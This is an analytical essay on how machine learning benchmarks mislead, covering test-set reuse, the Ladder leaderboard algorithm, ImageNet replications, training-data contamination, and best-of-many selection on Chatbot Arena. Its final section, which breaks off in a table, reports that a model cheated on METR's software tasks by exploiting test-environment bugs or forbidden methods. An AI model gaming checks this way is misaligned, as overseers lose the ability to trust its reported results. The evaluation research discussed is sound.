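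Dehghani and colleagues suggest that researchers might have put more effort into convolutional networks, which process text through small sliding windows, if GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, had used different but equally reasonable tasks. By their count, seven of GLUE's eight tasks require a model to compare two or more pieces of text. Transformers have an advantage on such tasks because they can process the pieces together and relate each word in one to the words in the other. Dehghani and colleagues did not test other sets of tasks, so their suggestion remains a conjecture. But researchers did face pressure to use GLUE, since every paper they checked that proposed an improvement to pretrained language models and had more than 500 citations included tests on it.

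An average over many tasks can be the right measure for someone who needs an all-rounder, such as model B in the example above. Fixing the tasks in advance also prevents researchers from picking tests that suit their method. Dehghani and colleagues warn that this can happen in recommender systems, which suggest films or products, because researchers there have more freedom to choose their own data and metrics. They call this rigging the lottery. They credit shared benchmarks with much of the field's progress and don't propose to abandon them.

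### Costs that a leaderboard leaves out

Choosing different benchmark tasks would not help a user whose main problem is a model's cost. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) borrows the term "utility" from economics, where it means the satisfaction a consumer gets from a good. The paper treats both the leaderboard and the people who use language models as consumers. The leaderboard's utility comes from accuracy, while users may also care about a model's size, speed, energy use and fairness.

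Suppose one model answers 91% of questions correctly but needs a room of servers, while another answers 90% and runs on a phone. An app developer might well choose the second, but a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy alone would place it lower. If enough researchers respond to that ranking, fewer will work on small models. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that leaderboards have in this way led researchers to build more accurate models while sacrificing efficiency, fairness and robustness.

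They want leaderboards to require figures on such practical matters, so that users can rank the models by their own needs. Some of these figures are hard to compare, because speed depends on the hardware and people disagree about how to measure fairness. If every user has a different ranking, researchers have no single winner to chase. That would weaken the pressure toward one kind of model, but it would also lose some of the clarity that made the contest useful. Printing model size and running cost beside the existing ranking still seems worth doing, since people who only want accuracy can ignore them.

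### Judging papers by their ideas

A more radical proposal is to stop treating score gains as the main sign of a good paper. In the conference position paper *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues that reviewers should judge the idea, meaning a claim about how or why a system behaves as it does, with stated limits. Researchers would say what observable pattern their idea predicts, which he calls its signature, and then design an experiment to look for it.

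His worked example, which uses hypothetical results, tests the idea that a language model keeps more closely to the topic of its prompt as the prompt gets longer. If so, the similarity between the prompt and the model's continuation should rise with prompt length. A researcher would take 200 private documents, cut prompts of 10 to 200 tokens (words or fragments of words) from them, and feed these to several openly available models. An older type of network, which lacks the mechanism proposed to explain the effect, would serve as a control. If similarity stayed flat or fell in the newer models, the idea would be wrong.

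None of this needs a record score or a large budget. Diaz-Rodriguez asks reviewers not to reject such a paper mainly for lacking a state-of-the-art result, or to demand larger models when the claim isn't about size. He thinks current habits impose a "complexity premium" that favours rich laboratories and discourages small, focused experiments.

He acknowledges the worry that people will tune their own experiments, perhaps without noticing, until the results confirm a favourite idea. He answers that explicit predictions and controls can make these tests as rigorous as a benchmark. They would help, but a control only rules out the alternatives that someone thought of. Letting each author design the test also brings back some of the problems from around 1960, when each laboratory tested its character reader on its own samples. An independent group could repeat the experiment on its own data,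 but only if it thought that was worth doing.

Diaz-Rodriguez also mentions the view that benchmarks are indispensable for coordination, which I think is the more serious difficulty. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) reports interviews with language researchers, some of whom remembered a time when "everybody knew each other" and people judged a system by watching a demonstration. Benchmarks spread as the field expanded in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and some interviewees saw them as a way to keep track of progress once researchers could no longer do so through personal contacts. A newcomer can try to improve a published score without knowing its authors or sharing their theory. If every idea had a separate signature, the newcomer would first have to work out whether two papers were measuring the same thing.

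Koch and colleagues point out in their 2021 study that a rich institution can pay to collect a data set once and share it with everybody. The concentration that gives twelve institutions so much influence therefore also makes it cheaper for others to take part, at least until they can't afford the computing.

Reviewers can accept work that doesn't claim to beat existing methods. Lotfi and colleagues recall "Generative Adversarial Nets", a 2014 paper that describes training one network to make images and another to tell them from real ones. The paper did not claim that its images were better than those of existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

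## Do researchers overfit a test set that everyone reuses?

Textbooks tell researchers to score a finished model on the test set once. A 1973 textbook on pattern recognition warned against "training on the testing data", and a standard statistics text still advised in 2017 keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021) quote both warnings in *fairness and machine learning* and point out that hardly anyone follows them. Popular test sets often go through tens of thousands of evaluations, and researchers use the results to decide what to try next. This reuse has done surprisingly little harm in the benchmarks and contests that people have checked, although in theory it could make the scores worthless.

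### How far off can a score be?

Suppose researchers fix k classifiers before anyone scores them, and then score them all on n independent test examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, says that the chance of one classifier's score being off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of the k scores is off by that much is at most k times as large. Setting 2k·e^(−2ε²n) equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

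ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, no score is off by more than ε. For 1,000 classifiers, 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, ε is 2.3 percentage points. For a single classifier it is 1.4 points, and for a million it is 3.0, because ε depends on the number of classifiers, k, only through a logarithm. Researchers can therefore evaluate many methods on one test set, provided nobody uses earlier scores on it to design a method.

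Feedback breaks that condition badly, as a contest with nothing to learn shows. Suppose the organisers set 10,000 yes-or-no labels by tossing a coin, so no method can expect to score more than 50% on fresh labels. A contestant submits 1,000 random lists of answers and sees each list's score. One might score 50.6% and another 49.3%. The contestant reverses every answer in the lists that scored below half, which turns 49.3% into 50.7%, and then takes a majority vote of all 1,000 lists on each label.

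The score of a random list has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or half a point here. After the reversals, the lists score above half by 1/√(2πn) on average, or 0.4 points. Each list therefore votes correctly on a given label about 50.4% of the time. Among k lists, the number of correct votes averages k/2 + k/√(2πn), with a standard deviation of about √k/2. The average is above the k/2 needed for a majority by √(2k/(πn)) standard deviations, so the expected accuracy of the vote on this test set is

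Φ( √(2k/(πn)) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For these numbers it is Φ(0.25), or about 60%. With 10,000 lists it would be 79%. The contestant has learned nothing that would help on fresh labels, where the expected accuracy is still 50%.

The leaderboard is now wrong by ten points, although the formula for ε allowed only 2.3. The formula covered the 1,000 random lists but not the final vote, because the contestant chose that vote after seeing the lists' scores. There are 2^1000 ways to choose which lists to reverse, each of which leads to a possible final vote. Replacing k with 2^1000 raises ε to about 19 points, which covers the error.

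In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a version of this attack that discards the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them. They prove that the false gain grows at least in proportion to √(k/n). Rounding the scores is a weak defence, because this holds even if the organisers round to the nearest 1/√n, which is one percentage point on 10,000 labels.

### Showing contestants less

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a contestant a new score only when it is clearly better than that contestant's previous best. The organisers choose a margin η and calculate each submission's error rate privately. If the error rate is lower than the contestant's best so far by more than η, they publish the new rate, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise they publish the old best again.

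In the coin-flip contest, the contestant now learns nothing from most of the random lists. If 1,000 of them arrive one after another, only seven or eight on average will set a new record, even if no margin is required. The contestant gains very little from a vote among so few lists.

The proof that this works against any strategy relies on counting the different records of feedback a contestant could have seen. An error rate lies between 0 and 1 and every published improvement is at least about η, so the published score can change only about 1/η times. A complete record consists of the times of those changes and the new values. There are far fewer such records than the 2^k possible patterns of reversal, and the formula for ε still holds with k replaced by the number of records. A larger η allows fewer records but makes the published score coarser. The best choice of η gives an error of order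 (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3).

This guarantee is loose. For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 examples, it allows an error of up to about 16 points at 95% confidence, even with the best choice of η. But the bound barely grows with the number of submissions, reaching only about 19 points for a million. The Ladder did much better than this in Blum and Hardt's simulation of the attack on 4,000 leaderboard labels. Its published score was off by no more than one would expect from the luckiest of the random lists, while an ordinary leaderboard's score was strongly inflated.

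The guarantee covers only the best score so far, not the score of every submission. This lets the Ladder avoid a limit established in earlier work. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than n² questions about a data set of n examples if each question may depend on the previous answers. The guarantee also assumes that each contestant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports that the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one person holds. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) later added randomness to the algorithm and reduced the worst-case error from the order of n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4).

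Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a contest on judging photographs, run by Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. They used a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin with a statistical test. The only change in the top ten of the final ranking was that sixth and eighth place swapped. The Ladder would have done these contestants little harm, but the contest showed hardly any overfitting for it to prevent.

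### New photographs for old benchmarks

One way to find out whether researchers have overfitted a test set is to make another one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, whose small photographs fall into ten classes. They copied the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10 they took 2,000 images from the same larger collection, and two graduate students on the team played the part of the original student labellers. For ImageNet they took 10,000 pictures that people had uploaded to Flickr, a photo-sharing site, at around the same time as the originals. They paid online workers to pick out the pictures that matched each class, with instructions based on the original ones. Then they tested about a decade's worth of models on the old and new images. These are some of the results:

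| Benchmark and model | Accuracy on old images | Accuracy on new images | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10: cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

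Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. When models were allowed five guesses per image, as in the ImageNet contest, the best model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

A drop of this size looks like overfitting, but it could have other causes. Let L_S be a model's error on the old test set and L_D its error on the whole population from which those images came, and let S′ and D′ stand for the new test set and its population. Then

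L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

The first bracket measures adaptive overfitting, the second measures the difference between the two populations, and the third measures chance variation in the new sample. With 10,000 images, chance should account for about one point at most. Recht and colleagues compared early models with late ones to separate overfitting from a difference in populations. The late models came after years of tuning on the same test images, so overfitting should have affected them most. In the extreme case, accuracy would have kept rising on the old images but stalled on the new ones.

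Each point of accuracy gained on the old images went with a gain of more than a point on the new ones. In percentage points, accuracy on the new ImageNet images was about 1.11 times the old accuracy, minus 20.2. On CIFAR-10 it was about 1.69 times the old accuracy, minus 72.7.

Recht and colleagues conclude from the slopes above 1 that the better models were also more robust, but a harder test can produce such slopes by itself. Their own illustration of how such straight lines could arise shows how. It gives each model a skill s and each image a difficulty. In the simplest case, where all images are equally difficult, the accuracy is Φ(s − difficulty). Two models with skills of 1.5 and 1.0 score 93% and 84% on images of difficulty 0, and 84% and 69% on images of difficulty 0.5. The gap grows from 9 points to 15, although neither model has changed. The slopes are therefore poor evidence of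 robustness, but they are still good evidence against severe overfitting, which would have lowered them.

It is less clear why the new images were harder. The share of workers who picked a picture as matching its class gives some idea of how easily people recognise it. When the team made another test set from the pictures that the most workers had picked, models scored about 2 points higher than on the original. This set and the main new one both had correct labels and came from the same pool of photographs, yet average accuracy differed between them by 14 points, roughly the whole range covered by the networks after AlexNet. But the main new set was no harder than the original by this measure, since workers picked its images 73% of the time on average, compared with 71% for the originals. Something else must have made it harder for the models, and the experiment doesn't identify what.

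### The same check on 120 contests

Recht and colleagues could not rule out a form of overfitting that inflates every model's score by the same number of points. Testing for it requires a fresh sample from exactly the same population, which Kaggle's contests provide. Kaggle usually splits the test data at random into a public part, which it uses for the running leaderboard, and a private part, which it uses once to decide the winner.

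*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Most showed little or no sign of overfitting. Even among the top submissions, any overfitting typically amounted to less than one point of accuracy. Most contests with large gaps between the two scores had some fault in their design. In one, on decoding brain recordings, the organisers had divided the data by person instead of at random. Another used only 500 reviews, 100 of them in the private part.

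This is stronger evidence than the new photographs, because the random split removes any difference between the populations, and the contestants used many kinds of model. Roelofs and colleagues also question whether limiting reuse makes scores more reliable. They can't settle this with Kaggle data, because Kaggle limits how often a team can submit. Contestants also have a reason to avoid overfitting to the public score, since they know the private score decides the prize. Researchers who report results on a public benchmark are usually not tested on private data afterwards.

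### Why the worst case didn't happen

One explanation is that researchers follow something like the Ladder without meaning to. They publish a method if it clearly beats the previous best, and leave their other attempts unpublished. Barocas and colleagues call this the leaderboard principle. It explains why researchers as a group learn little from one test set. It is less convincing for a single laboratory, where researchers can see the score of every failed attempt if they have the test labels.

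The models may also be too similar for much overfitting to occur. Researchers train a few kinds of networks on the same training data, so the number of really different candidates may be much smaller than the number of evaluations. Recht and colleagues noticed that convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, shared many of their errors on CIFAR-10.

When two models make similar errors, the difference between their scores is also more precise than either score alone. Suppose each model is 80% accurate on 10,000 images. If their mistakes were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 0.57 points. If exactly one model is right on only 4% of the images, the standard error falls to 0.2 points, because an unusually hard batch of images lowers both scores and leaves their difference almost unchanged.

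The number of classes may also matter, and Roelofs and colleagues cite theoretical work on this. In the coin-flip contest, learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one, but with ImageNet's 1,000 categories it rules out only one. The attack also requires someone to try to recover the labels, whereas most researchers are trying to improve a method. Recht and colleagues say their experiments offer little reason to prefer the Ladder explanation to the one about similar models, and both could easily be true.

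### Rankings without reliable scores

Moritz Hardt, who helped design the Ladder and wrote *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, thinks these results show that benchmarks are mainly useful for ranking models, and that they can do this well even if the scores themselves don't carry over to other data. On this view, it means very little to say that computers can classify images with 95% accuracy, because the number depends so heavily on the choice of images, but a finding that one network design beats another may hold much more widely.

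Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested this with ImageNot, a data set that they made as different from ImageNet as they could. It matches ImageNet's size, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, but shares none of its classes. ImageNet has well over 100 breeds of dog, while ImageNot has unrelated classes such as cleats. Human workers checked ImageNet's labels, but nobody checked ImageNot's. A program chose its images from a huge collection of web pictures by comparing captions with dictionary definitions of the classes, so many labels are wrong.

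They then took nine network designs, from AlexNet in 2012 to designs of the early 2020s, and trained each from scratch on the new data. This is a harder test than running finished ImageNet models on new pictures, because it checks whether the designs would have looked like improvements if the field had used another benchmark all along. Because they knew the ranking they hoped to see, they gave every design the same tuning budget and widened the range of settings only if a model failed to train.

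The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. AlexNet's accuracy fell from about 57% to 40% and the best network's from about 85% to 60%, but the best network was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both data sets. Across all nine designs, accuracy relative to AlexNet had a correlation of 0.99 between the two data sets.

Wrong labels need not change how models rank. If a fraction e of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, a model with true accuracy a will have a measured accuracy of e + (1 − 2e)a, which rises with a as long as e is below one half. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% will score 74% and 68%. The order is preserved, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, so it takes more examples to detect. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' summary of work by Hardt's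 group, reports a proof that organisers with unreliable labellers should collect just one label for each example. The calculation above assumes that the labelling mistakes are random. If they resemble one model's mistakes, that model gains an unfair advantage.

The ImageNot result is impressive but narrower than it looks. Salaudeen and Hardt chose influential designs, judging influence partly by whether popular software libraries included them. Designs that worked only on ImageNet would probably not have become so popular, so the sample favours designs that transfer. They also mention an earlier study in which rankings did not fully carry over to some smaller and older data sets, although the correlation was still strong. The experiment also can't reveal designs that nobody developed further because they did badly on ImageNet, even if they would have come first on the new data.

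Rankings are also much better at separating generations of models than at identifying the best model. The nine designs span about a decade and 28 points of ImageNet accuracy. In the Kaggle photograph contest, Blum and Hardt used the private data to compare the leader on the public leaderboard with each of the next nine submissions. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found that only the eighth and ninth differed significantly from the leader.

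Flawed labels can also make a ranking less reliable at the top. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about a fifth of ImageNet's images have more than one plausible label. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compares models' accuracy on the original labels with their accuracy on corrected ones. The two were closely correlated among the weaker half of the models, but less so among the best. Judged by the corrected labels, several models were already more accurate than the original labels. Beyond that point, a model can rank higher by reproducing the labellers' mistakes.

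### Faults that fresh data would not reveal

Test-set reuse is one of many ways that evaluation can fail. In *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 survey papers on evaluation from across machine learning and sorted the failures those papers described. Some occur within a single benchmark, and others occur when researchers generalise from it to a wider task. The first group includes test-set reuse, differences between versions of the same program, errors in building the test set, and weak baselines.

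They report that even a decade of reuse had caused little or no overfitting on popular benchmarks, and they list MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the Netflix Prize among those that people had checked. They add that this evidence comes mostly from classification, and that tasks where the answer is a quantity may be more vulnerable. The other faults had done visible damage:

| Fault | Example that Liao and colleagues give |
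|---|---|
| Different versions of a program | The best version of one reinforcement learning method, which learns by trial and error, earned a reward of nearly 2,000 on a test task, and another version earned 500 |
| Different versions of a metric | Details of the calculation can change a translation score by 1.8 points, when 0.14 points separated first and second place on one leaderboard |
| Errors in the test set | About 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100 had duplicates in the training set |
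| Weak baselines | Well-tuned matrix factorisation, the method that the Netflix Prize made popular, beat all the newer recommendation methods in the comparisons |

The review doesn't measure how common each fault is, and people tend to write critical surveys about areas where they suspect trouble. It still suggests that the problem textbooks emphasize most is not the most serious one. None of the checks described so far would detect weak baselines. If researchers tune their new method for months and run the old one with its default settings, the new method will score higher, probably on a fresh test set too, but they would be wrong to conclude that the new idea caused the improvement.

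The defence of rankings is also limited because a leaderboard ranks a design together with everything its developers did to tune it. In 2018, a collection of training tricks raised the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, an older network, by four percentage points and put it ahead of newer designs that were thought to be better. ImageNot could compare the designs themselves because Salaudeen and Hardt gave each the same tuning budget, which few leaderboards require.

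### What changes with language models

Hardt's defence of rankings therefore depends on several conditions. The competing methods should learn from the same training data, which should not include the test examples. Developers should tune the methods with similar care. The gaps between scores should be larger than the noise, and there should be one task and one metric, or at least several that mostly agree. ImageNet met these conditions fairly well, apart from equal tuning.

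Large language models break the condition about training data most clearly. Most ImageNet competitors trained on the same million or so photographs, so a higher score usually pointed to a better method. Companies that build language models collect their own text and often keep it private, so a higher score may come from a better method, more text, or text that includes the test questions or close copies of them. Language models are also usually ranked by an average over many tasks, and the recalculated SuperGLUE rankings showed that the winner can change with the choice of tasks.

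Most ImageNet papers tuned and reported their models on a set of images whose labels anyone could download, and Recht and colleagues reproduced this set. Years of unrestricted scoring left the ranking of models largely intact, so free access to the test answers is not the main difference. ImageNet researchers used the answers to choose between models, but did not put the test images into the training data.

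Someone choosing a chatbot may care only whether the model that scores higher is also better at the work they need done. The ImageNot experiment doesn't show that it will be. Salaudeen and Hardt found that the rankings held when they retrained every design on the same new data, which outsiders can't do with a commercial language model whose training text and code are private.

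## How can a language model's score rise without the ability the test is named for?

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it copied from the web. They then usually fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. Either stage can raise a benchmark score while barely improving the ability the benchmark is named for. A score can also rise without extra training if a company publishes only its best result or if the model can score well without doing the task as intended.

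### Test questions in the training data

Organisers publish many benchmarks online, so the questions can end up in the web text that companies collect for pretraining. This is called contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Unlike adaptive overfitting, it can let a model repeat an answer from its training text.

The clearest way to look for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. They hired people to write problems with about as many steps as the originals, without help from any language model. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed checks that included a second person solving each problem independently. The team kept 1,205 whose answers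 were, as a group, about as large as those in GSM8K, and called the set GSM1k.

The comparison is only fair if the new problems are no harder than the old ones, and difficulty had been a problem with the new ImageNet photographs. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models trained only on data from before GSM8K's release also scored about the same on both sets.

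Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, whatever its size, but the leading models of mid-2024 did about as well on them as on GSM8K. Zhang, Da and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to the exact wording of the GSM8K test set. A high probability suggests that the model had trained on that text. Models with higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. Memorisation therefore probably explains part of the drop, but most of the variation between models has some other cause.

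A model with an inflated score could still be capable. Phi-2, a small model whose accuracy fell by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model more than 25 times its size.

The reason the leading models had no drop is less clear. Their developers may have filtered the training data well, or the models may have trained on the questions but been able to solve them without memorised answers. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. If they are right, the result is weak evidence about harder tests, since memorised answers help most on questions that a model can't otherwise solve. They also cite a study that turned existing benchmark problems into templates and filled in new numbers. It found signs of substantial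 contamination on MATH, a harder benchmark, even in leading models.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* describes a more extreme case from 2023. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems that had appeared on Codeforces, a programming contest website, before 5 September 2021, but it solved none of the easy problems added later. Nobody had matched the two groups as carefully as in GSM1k, but a difference in difficulty does not easily explain a drop to zero, since the site rated both groups as easy.

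Developers usually try to remove test questions from the training data, for instance by deleting any text that shares a long run of words with a benchmark. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check, which compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks to find identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks that are similar in meaning. Outsiders can't repeat such a check on private training data, and a 2024 study cited in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* found that developers reported figures on the overlap between training data and tests for only 9 of 30 models.

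### Practice on the kind of question tested

A company can remove every test question from its training data and still prepare a model for the test. It can add thousands of multiple-choice questions on other subjects, or choose whichever of two mixtures of web text gives better benchmark scores. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this training on the test task. The researchers don't regard it as malpractice, since a developer who wants a model to answer questions has good reason to train it on questions.

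Some researchers openly select training data that resembles the benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes ranking web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and, by default, keeping the top tenth of the text. Comparing every document with every example would take too long, so the method trains a small program to predict which documents would rank highly.

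The trouble starts when someone compares a model that has had this practice with one that hasn't. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took 56 models that had been through pretraining only and split them at November 2023, because technical reports from about that time began to mention such practices. Newer models have often used more computing power as well, and the analysis had to allow for this. They estimated each model's pretraining computation C as six times its number of adjustable weights times the number of words and word fragments in its training text. They then fitted

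A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε,

where A is a model's accuracy, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and c is the point at which scores begin to rise above guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, ε is noise, and α says how fast accuracy grows with computation. The number of interest is θ, the newer models' lead at equal computation.

Next they trained every model on the same material before testing it again. For MMLU, the multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, they used about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K they used about 600,000 mathematics problems.

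| Comparison | Benchmark | Lead before equal preparation | Lead after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| Newer models over older ones | GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with practice over older models without it | MMLU | 8.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Older models with practice over older models without it | GSM8K | 22.3 points | 0.6 points |

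None of the leads in the last column is statistically significant. The lower two rows come from a control experiment in which the team fine-tuned some of the older models. This practice alone produced a lead of the same size, and the lead again disappeared after both groups had further training.

The newer models seem to have been better at multiple choice, and memorised questions probably can't explain their lead on MMLU. Researchers normally score two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, by checking which of four answers the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Scored that way, the newer models had no significant lead. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the four answers and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. A model that had memorised the answers should have done well in both formats.

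The newer models' lead on GSM8K may have reflected real ability, even though it disappeared. Working through 600,000 mathematics problems can teach a model arithmetic as well as exam technique. If that is what happened, the newer models were better at arithmetic as released, and users would have noticed. This explanation works less well for MMLU. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that MMLU's practice questions focus on reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge. The practice presumably taught the older models how to answer such questions but few of the facts.

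After equal preparation, models trained with more computation still scored higher. On MMLU, the formula above fitted the scores better than before, accounting for 98.9% of the variation instead of 94.3%. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that the more models practised a task, the less sign there was of "emergence", the sudden appearance of an ability once models reach a certain scale. With practice, smaller models also scored better than guessing.

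Equal preparation may also make language-model benchmarks defensible as rankings. That defence worked for ImageNet partly because the competing models had learned from the same photographs. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after fine-tuning every model on that benchmark's training examples. Kendall's rank correlation between two benchmarks averaged 0.52 before fine-tuning and 0.76 after, so two benchmarks agreed on average about the order of roughly 76% of pairs of models before and 88% after, ignoring ties. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

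The method is laborious. It took 1,464 fine-tuned models, the largest with only 14 billion weights, and it requires a training set for every benchmark. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* warns that, on reasoning tasks, the same model can get quite different scores depending on which training set the testers choose, and it proposes a form of equal preparation that needs no training set. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt say that their rankings describe a model's potential after adaptation. Someone who wants to use a chatbot as it comes still needs the ordinary score, which includes the effect of practice.

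### Publishing the best of many attempts

Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, seems well protected from both problems. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, so there is no fixed list of questions to leak. The site assumes that model i beats model j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ), where πᵢ and πⱼ are the models' strengths. It finds the strengths that best fit the votes and converts them into ratings of around 1,000 or more.

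*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It reports that the organisers let a few companies test several unreleased variants of a model at once, choose one and keep the other scores private. By its count, Meta tested 27 such variants between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10. It found none from academic laboratories.

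Testing many variants and reporting the best score raises the result even if the variants are all equally good. Suppose each of 27 variants has the same true rating, and the measured rating differs from it by random noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. The chance that one variant's noise is below x points is Φ(x/10), so the chance that all 27 are below x is Φ(x/10)²⁷. This is one half at x = 19.5, so the luckiest variant has an even chance of being overrated by at least 19.5 points. On average, it will be overrated by about 20 points. The average would be about 6 points with two variants and 15 with ten, so most of the gain comes from the first few extra attempts. On the scale normally used for chess ratings, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the time.

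Noise of 10 points is realistic for an Arena rating. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to the Arena twice without telling the organisers, and the copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 10 if these are the usual 95% margins. A 17-point gap is therefore unremarkable, but a company that could publish the higher rating and withdraw the lower one would still benefit from the difference.

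They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which received scores of 1059 and 1097, with nine other models ranked between them. This gap is harder to call an illusion. If visitors prefer one version, a sensible developer will release it, and only the part of its lead that comes from luck is false. The paper's simulations don't settle how large the gain usually is, because they show about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Noise of 10 points would produce gains of only 15 points from 10 variants and 19 from 20. To gain as much as the simulations suggest, a company would need variants that differ considerably in how much people like them.

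The organisers could remove the false part of the score by discarding the private votes and rating the chosen variant on new ones, much as Kaggle awards prizes using data that the running leaderboard never used. Singh and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which the organisers would publish every score permanently and limit how many variants a company can test at a time, perhaps to three.

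Private testing also gives companies data, because they can see what visitors ask their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together accounted for 29.7%. The organisers also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka. The organisers had committed to consistent rates in a policy published in December 2024.

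To test how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from the Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 requests from Arena visitors, with another language model judging the answers instead of human voters. The copies beat a rival model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. The abstract reports a relative gain of up to 112%, which is a rise of 26 points on ArenaHard. The study did not measure the gain on the Arena itself. Accuracy on MMLU fell slightly, from 66.5% without Arena data to 64.4% and 65.9% with it.

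This is training on the test task again, and the Arena's changing questions only partly prevent it. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the requests they received in December 2024 came up again word for word in January. The experiment shows what a company could gain from the data, but not that any company trained on it for this purpose or that visitors would have been wrong to like the result.

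Most of the team worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the Arena and has an interest in the outcome, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also says that some of the problems may have built up gradually, as the organisers of what began as an academic project made concessions to large companies. Its figures on removed models show a smaller gap between proprietary and open models than its other figures do. The organisers had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, often without notice, including 80% of the proprietary models and nearly 90% of the open ones.

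### Passing the test without doing the task

Some newer benchmarks give a model a computer and a software task, and a program checks the work. The model can sometimes pass the check without doing the task. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found so much of this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June that it couldn't give a reliable result.

METR measures a "time horizon": the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. It counts as cheating any attempt that exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested with its standard software. Its time horizon depends mostly on what one does with those attempts:

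| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
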